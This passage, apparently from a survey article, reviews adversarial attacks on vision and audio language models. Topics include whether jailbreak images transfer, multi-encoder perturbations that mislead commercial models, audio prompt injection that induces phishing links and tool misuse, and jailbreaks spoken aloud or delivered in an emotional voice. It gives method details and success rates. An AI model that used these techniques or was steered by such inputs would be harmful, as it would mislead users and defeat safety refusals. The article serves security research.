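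Soft prompts did transfer, often at full strength, between 13 versions of a single Llama model that the researchers had fine-tuned on different datasets. The average cosine similarity between corresponding internal vectors was above 0.9 for these versions but below 0.05 for independent models. A second measure, which ignores rotations, was as high as 0.99 for some pairs of independent models. Rotated copies of the same representation would also have low cosine similarity and score high on the second measure, so the linear example looks less artificial.

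Gupta and colleagues then attacked 16 Prismatic models with text. They optimised a suffix, a string of text added to the end of a request, on two models at a time and tried it on the other 14. The best suffixes worked on every request for some of the 14 and on none for others. They tended to work better on models with the same kind of backbone as those they were optimised on, while sharing a vision encoder made little difference. This is weak evidence about encoders, because the researchers supplied no images for them to process.

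The paper's experiment with images was narrower than its abstract implies. The abstract reports that attacks can transfer when models' representations are sufficiently aligned after the connector. But when the researchers compared the connectors' outputs for 100 ordinary images, they found no pair of models with similar representations. They produced the attacks that did transfer by altering the vectors entering the language model instead of images. They skipped the encoder and connector, and optimised those vectors against the language model alone.

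Someone who uploads a picture to a chatbot cannot do this. The result still supports Schaeffer's suspicion about the connector, because attacks began to transfer once they bypassed it. Nobody in this study tested whether a jailbreak image would transfer between two models with aligned connectors.

### Is an image shared data?

Gupta and colleagues argue that text is the real data for these models, and that an image is more like a perturbation of the language model's activations, which they compare to a brain implant. This would explain why jailbreak images did not transfer, even though the definitions in the linear example imply that they should. Every model receives the same image file, so those definitions class a jailbreak image as a data-space attack.

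The comparison is somewhat persuasive for LLaVA-type models, where the language model learned from text before it received any images. But each language model also converts text into its own vectors, using its own table of word embeddings. The mathematics also doesn't establish where the boundary between data and representation belongs. Its guarantee that data-space attacks transfer depends on assuming that the two models agree on every possible input, including the attacked ones.

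Real models respond alike only to some kinds of input. Language models trained on much of the same internet text may respond alike even to strange text. But two multimodal models that describe ordinary photographs equally well may still react quite differently to a square of optimised static, because nothing in their training led them to process it similarly. This suggests that transfer simply requires both models to have learned to treat the attacked input in a similar way. Whether the attacker changes pixels, words or internal vectors would then matter only indirectly.

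Research on text jailbreaks supports this. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open language models. They measured how similar two models were by checking whether both placed the same harmless prompts close together in their internal representations. The more similar the models, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other, and no highly similar pair showed poor transfer.

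Angell and colleagues also trained models to imitate other models' answers to harmless requests. This made the representations more similar, and jailbreaks found on the imitating model then worked better on the model it had imitated. So representations matter for data-space attacks too, which blurs Gupta's division. But Angell's measure ignores rotations, so it would rate models A and B in the linear example as identical. It captures whether two models represent the same inputs as similar, which they can do without sharing internal coordinates.

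The same condition would explain why misperception attacks transfer more easily than jailbreak images, even to closed commercial models. Misperception attacks typically make one picture look like another to the encoder, and every multimodal model has learned what ordinary pictures mean. A jailbreak image optimized to produce a particular answer need not resemble anything. Gupta and colleagues note that, unlike Schaeffer's, some of the image attacks reported to transfer used meaningful content, some produced generally toxic text, and some aimed at one specific output rather than at obedience to any harmful request. They could not tell which difference was decisive.

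### Later jailbreak images that did transfer

Since 2025, several groups have reported more success, and their methods offer clues to why the earlier images failed. In *FORCE*, Lin, Paren and colleagues (2025) found that jailbreak images made for LLaVA-1.5 depended so closely on the exact model that a tiny random change to its weights was enough to stop an image from working. The images also relied increasingly on fine pixel patterns that carry little meaning. This fits Schaeffer's finding that further training gradually weakens an attack, and the explanation requires no distinction between data and representations.

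Lin and colleagues designed their attack to tolerate small changes and rely less on fine patterns, which improved its success rate modestly. On three open models with a LLaVA-type design, ordinary attacks succeeded on about half of the harmful requests when the researchers could try 100 different images for each. The new method raised that rate by about 12% in relative terms. With one try, ordinary attacks succeeded 26% to 53% of the time on one of the benchmarks. The main results don't include rates for harmless images, so some of these successes may be requests that the models would have answered anyway.

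In these tests, attacks did not consistently transfer better to models that shared the attacked model's encoder. With one try, the ordinary attack worked on 53% of requests for InstructBLIP, which has a Vicuna backbone like the attacked model's. It worked on 26% for a version of LLaVA-1.6 that has the same CLIP encoder as the attacked model but a different backbone. On another benchmark, with 100 tries, LLaVA-1.6 was more vulnerable than InstructBLIP. Even with 100 images per request, the improved attack succeeded no more than 19% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, and usually much less.

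Restricting the image has helped more, as Schaeffer's conjecture about freedom would predict. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) used a method called UltraBreak to compute a single image on one open model, Qwen2-VL. The method requires the image to keep working after random movement, rotation and rescaling, and it favours smooth patterns over pixel noise. As a result, shapes resembling written text appeared in the image. The researchers argue that these shapes work as cues for many models because so many learn to read text in pictures.

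On the AdvBench set of harmful requests, UltraBreak succeeded 52% of the time on five other open models, compared with 6% without an attack. That comparison overstates the image's effect, because the method also adds wording to each request that pushes the model to comply. A test without the image separates the two effects for four of the models. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Model | No attack | Added wording only | Added wording and image |
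|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 1.9 | 10.4 | 71.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 35.8 |
| LLaVA-1.6 (Mistral) | 21.4 | 91.2 | 92.9 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 2.1 | 2.1 | 30.0 |

The image made almost no difference to LLaVA-1.6, which the wording alone had already jailbroken. It made a large difference to the other three models, so a jailbreak image computed on a single model can transfer. When Cui and colleagues removed the restrictions on the image, its success rate fell from 35.8% to 2.3% on Qwen2.5-VL and from 30.0% to 9.4% on GLM-4.1V. It still worked on 63% of requests to the model it was made on. On three small commercial models, the full attack succeeded on 32% of a milder set of requests, compared with 20% without an attack.

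*Jailbreak Connectivity* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest rates. Images made on Qwen3-VL-8B succeeded 70% of the time on InternVL3.5-8B and 79% on Gemma-3-12B, while the same requests as plain text succeeded about 5% of the time. In the same study, Lin's method reached 66% and 75% on these models. These experiments used images optimised for particular requests, which is easier than Schaeffer's search for one image that works for many. Neither this study nor Cui's varied the encoder while keeping the backbone fixed, so neither can show that a shared encoder caused its successes.

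Zhang and colleagues also trained small networks on the target model's responses to earlier jailbreak images, to predict whether it will refuse an image's request and whether its answer will be harmful. An attacker would therefore need to query the target beforehand, which a provider might notice. These predictors seem to account for little of the success on the two open models, because Lin's method, which doesn't use them, did almost as well. On the commercial models, the attack succeeded 42% of the time against GPT-5.6 and 47% against Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 17% and 20% for an older method that simply puts harmful text into a picture.

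## Commercial models misled through public vision encoders

Images that only change how a model describes them work even on commercial models whose weights and encoders are secret. An attacker can prepare such an image using public encoders and needs nothing from the company except the ability to submit it.

### Matching a target image in several encoders

The attacker starts with two photographs. One is a source image, say of a cat, which the altered picture should still resemble to a person. The other is a target image, say of a fire hydrant, which the model should describe instead. Using M public encoders f₁ to f_M, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ, within the budget ε, that minimises

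D₁(f₁(x + δ), f₁(t)) + … + D_M(f_M(x + δ), f_M(t)),

where x is the source, t is the target, and each D measures how far apart two images are in one encoder's vectors. The commercial model plays no part in the calculation and receives only the finished image.

Using several encoders discourages perturbations that exploit a quirk of one. Suppose there are two encoders and distances run from 0 to 1. One perturbation reduces the distance to 0.1 in the first encoder but leaves it at 0.9 in the second, for a total of 1.0. Another reduces both distances to 0.4, for a total of 0.8, so the optimisation favours it. The attacker hopes that if a change makes several encoders represent the image as a fire hydrant, the secret encoder will too.

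Attacks succeed much more often when they use several encoders. In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2026), attacks that matched the target in three versions of CLIP succeeded about 60% of the time, averaged over GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, compared with 14% for attacks that used only one version.

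An attack's success also depends on which vectors it matches. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduced PRAF-Attack, which matches the target in the encoders' intermediate layers as well as at their outputs. Without the intermediate layers, its success rate on GPT-5.4 fell from 69% to 36% in a test with 100 image pairs. On LLaVA-1.6, an open model, it fell only from 94% to 90%. This suggests that the final vectors are more specific to each encoder than the intermediate ones, although one ablation isn't enough to establish that.

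### Five commercial models in August 2026

*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent of these studies. It used five public encoders: three versions of CLIP, the encoder of the small open model InternVL3-1B, and DINOv2, which was trained on images without captions. The method matches groups of similar patches as well as the summary of the whole image. It also requires the perturbation to keep working when the brightness and colour balance change. On six commercial models, again with 100 pairs, average success fell from 85.5% to 69.2% without the patch matching, and from 85.5% to 67.5% without the brightness and colour changes.

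For the main tests, they paired 1,000 source photographs with 1,000 target photographs from COCO and altered each source photograph within a budget of 16/255. The commercial model described both the altered image and the target, and GPT-4o rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, with at least 0.5 counting as a success. The table gives success rates in per cent for five models they tested in August 2026, alongside the rates for MPCAttack, an earlier method that uses the same encoders.

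| Model | MPCAttack | Jia and colleagues | Average similarity, Jia's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.0 | 55.7 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.5 | 61.4 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.9 | 59.6 | 0.49 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3 | 75.6 | 0.59 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3 | 81.2 | 0.65 |
| Average | 45.2 | 66.7 | 0.54 |

These results probably aren't due to a lenient judge, because a weak attack called COA scored only 0.1% on six slightly older commercial models with the same budget and judge. Random agreement between descriptions is therefore rare, and a perturbation of this size has to be well aimed to succeed. The stronger attack also didn't depend on choosing pairs that were already alike. The average CLIP similarity between source and target was 0.475 in successful attacks on those six models and 0.466 in failed ones.

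Newer models were not consistently harder to fool. On the same pairs, the attack succeeded 69.6% of the time against GPT-5.5, more often than against any of the three GPT-5.6 models. Its success rate fell from 82.2% on Claude Opus 4.8 to 75.6% on Claude Opus 5, but rose from 77.6% on Gemini 3.5 Flash to 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash. Against the earlier MPCAttack, the GPT-5.6 models had appeared more than twice as robust as the other two models, a much larger advantage, so some of their resistance was specific to that method.

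The 16/255 budget is four times the 4/255 that was enough to ruin LLaVA's captions. Yuan and colleagues' attack, again averaged over three commercial models, succeeded 4% of the time at 4/255, 28% at 8/255, 60% at 16/255 and 80% at 32/255. An attacker who needs the change to stay nearly invisible therefore has far less control than the headline results suggest. At 16/255, PRAF-Attack's images had an average structural similarity of 0.73 to the originals, where 1 means identical.

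### How similar is similar enough?

A success threshold of 0.5 is lenient, because the judge's instructions define 0.5 to 0.7 as the same subject with a different perspective or missing details, and 0.8 to 0.9 as the same subject with highly related descriptions. Wang and colleagues reported PRAF-Attack's success at five thresholds on the same attacked images. The table gives the success rates in per cent for four of the six commercial models.

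| Model | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.5 | 81.4 | 73.7 | 54.3 | 20.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.8 | 40.8 | 31.8 | 17.7 | 3.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 70.2 | 50.5 | 41.3 | 25.5 | 7.9 |
| Claude 4.7 | 76.5 | 60.0 | 49.6 | 30.7 | 9.5 |

On GPT-5.4, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 eliminates a third of the successes, and raising it to 0.8 eliminates 71%. The model often names the attacker's subject but gets the rest of the scene wrong.

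A model's descriptions of one photograph vary, so even the real target image would sometimes fail to match its own earlier description at the strict thresholds of 0.8 and 0.9. Wang and colleagues don't report how often this would happen, so the 17.7% rate could mean that the attack reproduces the target badly, or partly that the test is hard to pass.

The right threshold depends on the attacker's purpose. A threshold of 0.5 is reasonable for testing whether an attack can get a banned photograph past a content filter. Faking the amount on a receipt requires exact details, so even 0.9 may be too lenient. Wang and colleagues found that PRAF-Attack tends to fail when the target contains dense text, as a receipt does, and the source has strong textures.

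Jia and colleagues reported success only at a similarity threshold of 0.5, so there is no rate for the newer models at the stricter threshold of 0.8. But PRAF-Attack on GPT-5.4 and Jia's attack on GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly the same success rate at 0.5 (60.8% and 61.4%) and nearly the same average similarity (0.49 and 0.51). If the individual scores are also spread the same way, the success rate for GPT-5.6 Sol at 0.8 would be roughly 18%.

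Comparing the two attacks on the same model is more reliable. On GPT-5.4, with the same encoders, budget and threshold, Jia's attack succeeded 67.2% of the time and PRAF-Attack 60.8%. Each study drew its own target photographs and worded the request for a description differently, but both also ran MPCAttack on GPT-5.4 and got almost identical results, 39.0% and 38.3%, so these differences probably matter little.

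Other results on GPT-5.4 don't belong in that comparison. Yuan's attack succeeded 44.5% of the time, but it used only versions of CLIP. Zhang and colleagues reported 81.7% for their Grounding-Driven Attack with half the budget, but that attack was untargeted, so the higher figure doesn't mean the attacker had more control.

### One family of encoders or features that encoders share?

These attacks might work because commercial models use CLIP or close relatives of it, or because encoders trained in different ways learn similar features. The distinction matters to developers because avoiding CLIP is easier than avoiding every feature that image encoders tend to learn.

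*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (Qian and Kang, 2026) studies shopping agents, which are models that read a screenshot of a shop and choose a product. In the attack, a dishonest merchant alters the photograph of an expensive item so that an agent told to buy the cheapest one selects it instead. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, this worked in 82% of 200 scenarios on an agent built on the open model Qwen-VL. The agent chose the expensive item 4% of the time without an attack and 7% with random noise.

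Qian and Kang then tried the attack on other encoders. They list success rates of 82% for CLIP, 52% for EVA-CLIP, 45% for SigLIP and 39% for InternViT, and call the comparison preliminary. The 82% matches their white-box result, so they seem to have computed the attack on CLIP without using the other three encoders. CLIP's higher rate therefore may not mean that it is the weakest of the four, and an attack computed on SigLIP might produce the opposite ranking.

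The comparison doesn't isolate the encoder either. The attack combines two objectives. The first moves the product's vectors towards those of cheap goods, and the second optimises the complete model's choice of where to click. On the Qwen-VL agent, the first objective alone succeeded 39% of the time, the second alone 45%, and both together 82%. The table also lists the encoders without their language models, so a change of backbone may explain some of the drop. The table does show that the attack kept roughly half its strength on unfamiliar encoders, with a success rate well above that of random noise.

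Yuan and colleagues provide stronger evidence that some features are shared. They computed attacks on CLIP alone and tested them on six open models, whose encoders came from the CLIP, SigLIP and AIMv2 families. The attacks succeeded 87% of the time on GLM-4.6V, 81% and 78% on two sizes of Qwen3-VL, 69% on Kimi K2.5 and 57% on Llama 3.2, but only 28% on Gemma 3. The Gemma 3 figure may be inflated, because four weak attacks that almost never worked on the other models succeeded 9% to 16% of the time on it.

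Attacks can work better when they use other encoders alongside CLIP, though. Wang and colleagues added DINOv2 and the InternVL3-1B encoder to an earlier attack that used only versions of CLIP, and its average success rate on six open models rose from 56% to 68%. The largest gain, from 43% to 66%, was on InternVL3-78B, which is related to one of the added encoders. But InternVL3.5-14B is also related to that encoder and showed the smallest gain, from 63% to 71%, so the relationship explains only part of the improvement.

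Some evidence also points against shared features. Zhang and colleagues compared which image patches mattered most to different encoders. The top fifth of patches for SigLIP overlapped with those for two versions of CLIP by 0.156 and 0.095, where random choice would give about 0.111. The encoders therefore relied on largely different parts of an image. They could still share similar features, because two encoders can both represent a bus while relying on different patches of it.

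Together, the results suggest that different encoder families share some features. Avoiding CLIP should therefore give a company some protection against an attacker with one public encoder, but much less against an attacker who combines several. The tests on commercial models can't provide more evidence on this question, because outsiders don't know which encoders those models contain, or whether all of them have a separate encoder. A network trained on all modalities together could learn the same features and have the same weakness.

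Jia and colleagues' mathematical argument for transfer doesn't settle the question either. They prove that, under certain conditions, matching similar groups of patches moves a victim model closer to the target than matching all groups equally does. One condition is that changes that bring corresponding groups together in the public encoder also help against the victim. That is close to assuming that the two encoders share features, and the researchers note that their proof doesn't establish the condition for any particular closed model.

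### Why false descriptions transfer better than jailbreaks

According to Zhang and colleagues, an attack transfers only if the perturbation changes the output of the victim's encoder and that change then alters the complete model's answer. The second condition is easy to meet when the goal is a false description, because the developer trained the backbone to describe ordinary pictures.

A jailbreak image must also overcome the backbone's training to refuse. On this reading, an attacker can change what a model recognises in an image by manipulating visual features that many encoders share, but must control the behaviour of one particular backbone to override a refusal. That would explain why Schaeffer's jailbreak images failed to transfer even between models with the same encoder. It also fits Gupta and colleagues' argument that attacks on internal vectors transfer only when the models' representations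 line up.

Several results support this reading. The feature-matching attacks work on models from three companies even though the attacker never optimises any language model's answer. Extra reasoning doesn't undo the attacks, as one would expect if the error arises before the reasoning starts. When Yuan and colleagues switched on the models' reasoning modes, the success rate changed from 44.5% to 46.1% on GPT-5.4, from 76.8% to 74.0% on Claude Opus 4.6 and from 50.8% to 51.0% on Gemini 3 Flash. The perturbations are also fairly robust. JPEG compression reduced the average success rate of Jia's attack on six commercial models only from 85.5% to 80.3%, whereas a tiny random change to a model's weights disabled the early jailbreak images that Lin and colleagues studied.

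However, the evidence comes from separate studies that differ in more than the attacker's goal. The groups that produced false descriptions optimised images to match feature vectors in encoders, while Schaeffer and colleagues optimised images to produce particular answers from complete models. A false description could count as a success if it named the attacker's chosen subject, but a jailbreak had to produce a harmful and useful answer. None of the feature-matching studies measured refusals. Later jailbreak images also transferred better, so some of the original gap came from weak jailbreak methods.

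A fairer test would combine two encoders with two backbones to make four models, then compute both kinds of image with the same budget and similar methods. If the reading is right, false descriptions should transfer mainly between models that share an encoder, and jailbreaks mainly between models that share a backbone and have similar connectors. The reading would be wrong if jailbreak images worked on every backbone attached to the same encoder. It would also be doubtful if false descriptions stopped transferring whenever the connector changed, but that is unlikely because earlier attacks using EVA-CLIP disrupted captions from models with unrelated backbones.

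Some jailbreaks fall between the two cases. An attacker could choose a target picture that is itself a jailbreak, such as one containing a written request, and use public encoders to make a harmless-looking image resemble it. The attack would need only shared visual features, and it should succeed about as often as the target picture does when shown openly, or less often if the match is poor. If the altered image regularly succeeded where the target picture failed, the perturbation would have to be affecting the backbone in some way beyond changing what the image appears to show.

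## Speech models: noise aimed at the encoder and text attacks read aloud

Attackers can target a speech model in two ways. They can add noise to a recording so that the encoder outputs the vectors of a sentence nobody spoke, much as attacks on public vision encoders make a photograph of a cat resemble a fire hydrant to the encoder. They can also take a jailbreak that works when typed and have a computer voice read it aloud. The first attack exploits a weakness in the encoder, but the second needs the encoder to work well so that the language model receives the words intact.

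### One noise pattern for many recordings

Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, attacked Qwen2-Audio, whose encoder started as Whisper. They generated a spoken version of a chosen phrase and ran it through the encoder. Without using the language model, they then searched for a single noise pattern that, added to any recording, would bring the encoder's output close to its output for the phrase. They compared the two outputs moment by moment using cosine similarity. The noise could change each audio sample by at most 0.02, on a scale where full volume is 1.

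The researchers computed a separate pattern for each of three phrases, using audiobook recordings from the LibriSpeech collection. They tested each pattern on 1,000 new recordings from each of three sources: a harder part of LibriSpeech; MInDS-14, which has American, British and Australian speakers and telephone-style sound; and Speech Commands, which contains one-second recordings of single words. The table gives success rates in per cent.

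| Phrase | LibriSpeech | MInDS-14 | Speech Commands | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hey Qwen" | 79.4 | 78.1 | 61.0 | 72.8 |
| "Unlock the door" | 94.5 | 97.7 | 85.5 | 92.6 |
| "I will delete your data" | 89.0 | 92.0 | 93.6 | 91.5 |

An attack succeeded if the model's transcription matched the phrase exactly, ignoring capitalization, punctuation and spacing. For "Hey Qwen", Ziv and colleagues also accepted common misspellings of the name. This is much finer control than Zini and colleagues achieved with images, where the best targeted attack succeeded 47% of the time. But the tasks are not equally hard, since a phrase of two to five words contains much less detail than a photograph. Whisper's training on transcripts may also make it easy for the language model to extract words from the encoder's vectors.

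An exact transcription of the attacker's phrase shows that the model misheard the recording, but not that it would obey the phrase or answer a request it was trained to refuse. Qwen2-Audio had no reason to refuse here, since it would transcribe "Unlock the door" for anyone who said it. If the phrase were a harmful request, a perfect attack would achieve no more than speaking the request aloud, and the language model could still refuse. The results therefore don't support Ziv and colleagues' conclusion that safety measures in or after the language model are insufficient against such attacks.

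Random noise of the same size never produced any of the phrases. Ziv and colleagues did not run a more demanding comparison with the phrase itself, played quietly enough to stay within the budget. Speech models can sometimes pick out one voice beneath another, so part of the success might come from something close to faint speech.

They did run an attack through the complete model, but compared only the time and memory it needed. For the same number of steps, the encoder-only attack took about two minutes instead of seven and a half, and used half the memory. They give no success rate for the end-to-end attack, so it is unclear how much ignoring the language model lowers an attacker's success rate. They also don't specify whether they used OpenAI's public Whisper weights or the retrained copy inside Qwen2-Audio. An attacker facing a private model would have only the public weights.

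### The same encoder with a different language model

Ziv and colleagues attacked a single model, so their work passes the sufficiency test for misperception but provides no evidence on transfer. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide some in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*. They studied prompt injection by a third party who can alter a recording but doesn't know what the user will ask about it. With white-box access to 13 open models, they computed changes to the audio through the complete system and shaped them to sound like the natural echo of a room. The attack succeeded 79% to 96% of the time on average, depending on the kind of misbehaviour, when tested with user instructions that weren't used to compute the changes.

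They then tried altered recordings that had worked on Voxtral-Mini, an open model from Mistral, on two of Mistral's commercial models. One was the hosted version of Voxtral-Mini. The other, Voxtral-Small, has the same audio encoder but a language model with 24 billion parameters instead of 3 billion. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Misbehaviour | Voxtral-Mini, hosted | Voxtral-Small |
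|---|---|---|
| Claiming to be unable to hear | 97 | 57 |
| Refusing the user's request | 93 | 65 |
| Giving false information | 55 | 37 |
| Giving a phishing link | 52 | 14 |
| Taking on another identity | 71 | 55 |
| Misusing a tool | 65 | 41 |

The average fell from 72% to 45%, so more than half of the effect survived the change of language model. The phishing link attack weakened most, probably because the model has to reproduce the link character by character, whereas it can refuse a request in many different words. Schaeffer's jailbreak images transferred much less well than these attacks, usually failing even between models that shared an encoder.

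The shared encoder is a plausible reason for the transfer, but Mistral built both models and may have trained them on similar data. Chen, Wang and colleagues had no comparison model with a different encoder, and they acknowledge that their attacks transfer poorly between model families. The attack also worked partly through the language model. As the researchers optimised a recording, the language model's attention shifted from the user's instruction to the recording. A simple classifier using only these attention patterns detected 93% of the attacked recordings, or 69% when the attacker kept the shift small.

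Of the 13 models, only SpeechGPT resisted well. It converts sound into discrete tokens from a vocabulary of 1,000, and the attack got its exact target text into the answer 23% to 57% of the time. Two other token-based models have vocabularies of more than 16,000, and the attack worked about as well on them as on models with continuous vectors. Chen, Wang and colleagues suggest that a small vocabulary leaves less room for fine adjustments. This explanation is reasonable but rests on one model.

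### Text jailbreaks read aloud

In *The Alignment Curse*, Chen, Yu and colleagues tested whether an attacker needs to manipulate the sound at all. They used three published methods, PAP, AutoDAN-Turbo and ReNeLLM, to write text jailbreaks for 100 harmful behaviours from JailbreakBench, a standard test set. They then submitted the prompts both as text and as ordinary computer-generated speech to five models: two sizes of Qwen2.5-Omni, Qwen3-Omni, InteractiveOmni and OpenAI's GPT-4o-audio.

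A grading system called StrongReject scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how specifically and convincingly it fulfilled the harmful request. The figures below are average scores over the five models, not the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Attack | Typed | Spoken |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| PAP | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| ReNeLLM | 0.71 | 0.45 |

The researchers also ran four attacks designed for audio. Two of them averaged 0.62 but required the attacker to send text along with the sound. The two that used only sound averaged 0.23 and 0.24. Spoken PAP was therefore the strongest audio attack on average, and it scored highest on four of the five models. The exception was InteractiveOmni, on which Spoken PAP scored 0.35 and an attack built from recorded dialogue scored 0.69.

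To write these prompts, the attacker had to type to the target model, which many voice assistants don't allow. Chen, Yu and colleagues therefore also played prompts that had scored at least 0.75 on Qwen3-Omni to the other four models. PAP averaged 0.71, AutoDAN-Turbo 0.58 and ReNeLLM 0.48, compared with 0.21 and 0.27 for the two sound-only attacks.

This comparison favours the spoken text, because the researchers selected prompts that had already worked on one model, while the scores for the sound-only attacks cover all 100 behaviours. The conclusion still holds after correcting for this. The selection kept more than 70 prompts, so even if the spoken attacks had scored zero on every excluded behaviour, PAP would average about 0.5 over the full set and AutoDAN-Turbo about 0.4.

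For jailbreaks, then, typing the prompt is the easiest of these methods, and reading the same words aloud is often the next best. Neither exploits a flaw in the encoder. However, the study compared only black-box attacks, and noise computed with access to the model might do better.

### A bound on the difference between text and speech

Chen, Yu and colleagues explain the transfer with a theorem about the vectors inside the model. Take a set of prompts, and let P_text be the distribution of internal vectors when a user types them and P_audio the distribution when a user speaks them. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two distributions are. It is zero if they are identical, and it grows as typical vectors from spoken prompts become less likely under the distribution for typed ones. The theorem states that if

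KL(P_audio ‖ P_text) ≤ δ,

then for any kind of output, such as an unsafe answer,

|Pr(output from speech) − Pr(output from text)| ≤ √(δ/2).

For the proof, let f(z) be the probability that the model gives an unsafe answer when its internal vector is z. The typed attack's success rate is the average of f over P_text, and the spoken attack's is the average over P_audio. Because f lies between 0 and 1, the two averages differ by at most the total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of vectors. This distance is at most √(KL/2) by Pinsker's inequality.

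If δ is 0.08, the bound is √(0.08/2) = 0.2, so the success rates can differ by at most 20 percentage points. A jailbreak that succeeds 70% of the time as text must then succeed at least 50% of the time as speech. When δ reaches 2, the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

The bound works in both directions. With the same δ, an attack that succeeds only 5% of the time as text can succeed at most 25% of the time as speech, so refusals carry over as well as weaknesses, which the name "alignment curse" leaves out. A developer whose model refuses reliably in text should therefore want its internal vectors for speech to be as close as possible to those for text. Plain requests scored about the same typed (0.04) and spoken (0.05), which fits this. But the share of answers without a standard refusal phrase rose from 10% for typed requests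 to 26% for spoken ones, so the models refused less openly even though their answers were hardly more harmful.

Chen, Yu and colleagues also estimated the divergence for two of the models. On Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, PAP's divergence was 0.02, which limits the difference between typed and spoken scores to 0.10, and PAP scored 0.84 typed and 0.75 spoken. AutoDAN-Turbo's divergence was 0.22, which limits the difference to 0.33, and it scored 0.88 typed and 0.63 spoken. ReNeLLM's divergence was 3.33, too high to guarantee any limit, and its score fell from 0.62 typed to 0.36 spoken. The researchers attribute this to the loss of punctuation and layout, which ReNeLLM's prompts depend on and speech doesn't convey. On InteractiveOmni, the divergence exceeded 3 for all three methods, and each method's score fell by more than half in speech.

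The estimates match the results well, but the small ones may be too low. The researchers first compressed each vector to 15 numbers to make the calculation stable. Discarding information can reduce the KL divergence between two distributions but never increase it, so the divergence for the full vectors may exceed 0.02, and the true guarantee would then be weaker. The theorem also doesn't cover sounds designed to push the two distributions apart. Chen, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who alters the signal might defeat refusals that would otherwise carry over.

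### Why a cascade inherits the weaknesses of text

A cascade's language model receives only a transcript, so a correctly transcribed jailbreak works exactly as well spoken as typed. In the theorem's terms, the two distributions are identical and δ is zero. This holds even if the encoder inside the recogniser is perfectly robust to noise.

Recognisers can't transcribe every jailbreak accurately, though. They do much better with those that sound like normal speech. *Sirens' Whisper* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) generated speech from several kinds of jailbreak, transcribed it and counted the wrong words. Automated searches often produce strings of unrelated word fragments, which confuse a language model but are nearly unpronounceable. The word error rate was often above 75% for two methods of this kind, and below 5% for two methods that write natural sentences.

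End-to-end models vary in how closely they resemble a cascade. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, compared several of them with cascades that combined Whisper with the same language model. He measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. On sorting news stories by topic, the end-to-end model Ultravox and its matching cascade reached 0.93. When both were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time. In 81% of these shared errors, both had understood the words correctly, so those mistakes came from the language model. Qwen2-Audio agreed less with its own cascade, scoring between 0.54 and 0.85 on tasks that can be done from a transcript alone.

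Billa tested ordinary tasks, not attacks, but his results suggest that Ultravox would inherit its language model's text weaknesses almost completely, and Qwen2-Audio less predictably. He also found that background chatter hurt cascades less. When the chatter was as loud as the speech, one Whisper-based cascade lost 0.5 to 4.2 percentage points of accuracy, while the end-to-end models lost 3.9 to 12.7 on two of the three tasks. Computed noise may affect the two designs differently.

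An earlier study seems to contradict the finding that text jailbreaks transfer well to end-to-end models. In *AUDIOJAILBREAK*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2025) read text jailbreaks aloud to cascades and end-to-end models. Most of the attacks still worked on cascades, but the average success rate on end-to-end models was only 9.1%, compared with 42.7% on text models.

The theorem could explain why the two studies' results differ. Chen, Yu and colleagues deliberately chose recent models that treat speech and text alike, and spoken jailbreaks lost most of their effectiveness on the model with the largest divergence, InteractiveOmni. If the older models in *AUDIOJAILBREAK* had similarly large divergences, we would expect low transfer. However, the studies also used different jailbreak prompts and criteria for success, and Chen, Song and colleagues attribute the low transfer to end-to-end models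 processing sound directly. If the divergence is the reason, spoken text jailbreaks should become more effective as developers improve their speech models.

### The same words in a different voice

A speaker's tone or speed can be enough to make a model answer a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. Qian and Li (2026), in *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs*, had computer voices read harmful requests in six styles without changing the wording. After they removed faulty recordings, 95 requests remained. Qwen2-Audio gave unsafe answers to 4 of them when they were typed and to 4 when a neutral voice read them, so its refusals carried over to plain speech. But it gave unsafe answers to 32 when the same voice spoke quickly, 35 when the voice sounded angry and 38 when the voice sounded panicked.

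Emotional wording had much less effect. When Qian and Li added urgent or angry phrases to the requests and read them in a flat voice, the model gave 11 unsafe answers. On GPT-4o, at least one of the six styles worked for 15 of the 95 requests (about 16%), while the neutral voice alone had a success rate of about 2%. Part of that increase comes from having six attempts.

By the theorem, the success rate can rise from 4% to 40% only if the KL divergence between the model's internal vectors for the typed and the panicked requests is at least 2 × 0.358², or about 0.26. A small divergence for neutral speech therefore doesn't guarantee a small one for other ways of speaking.

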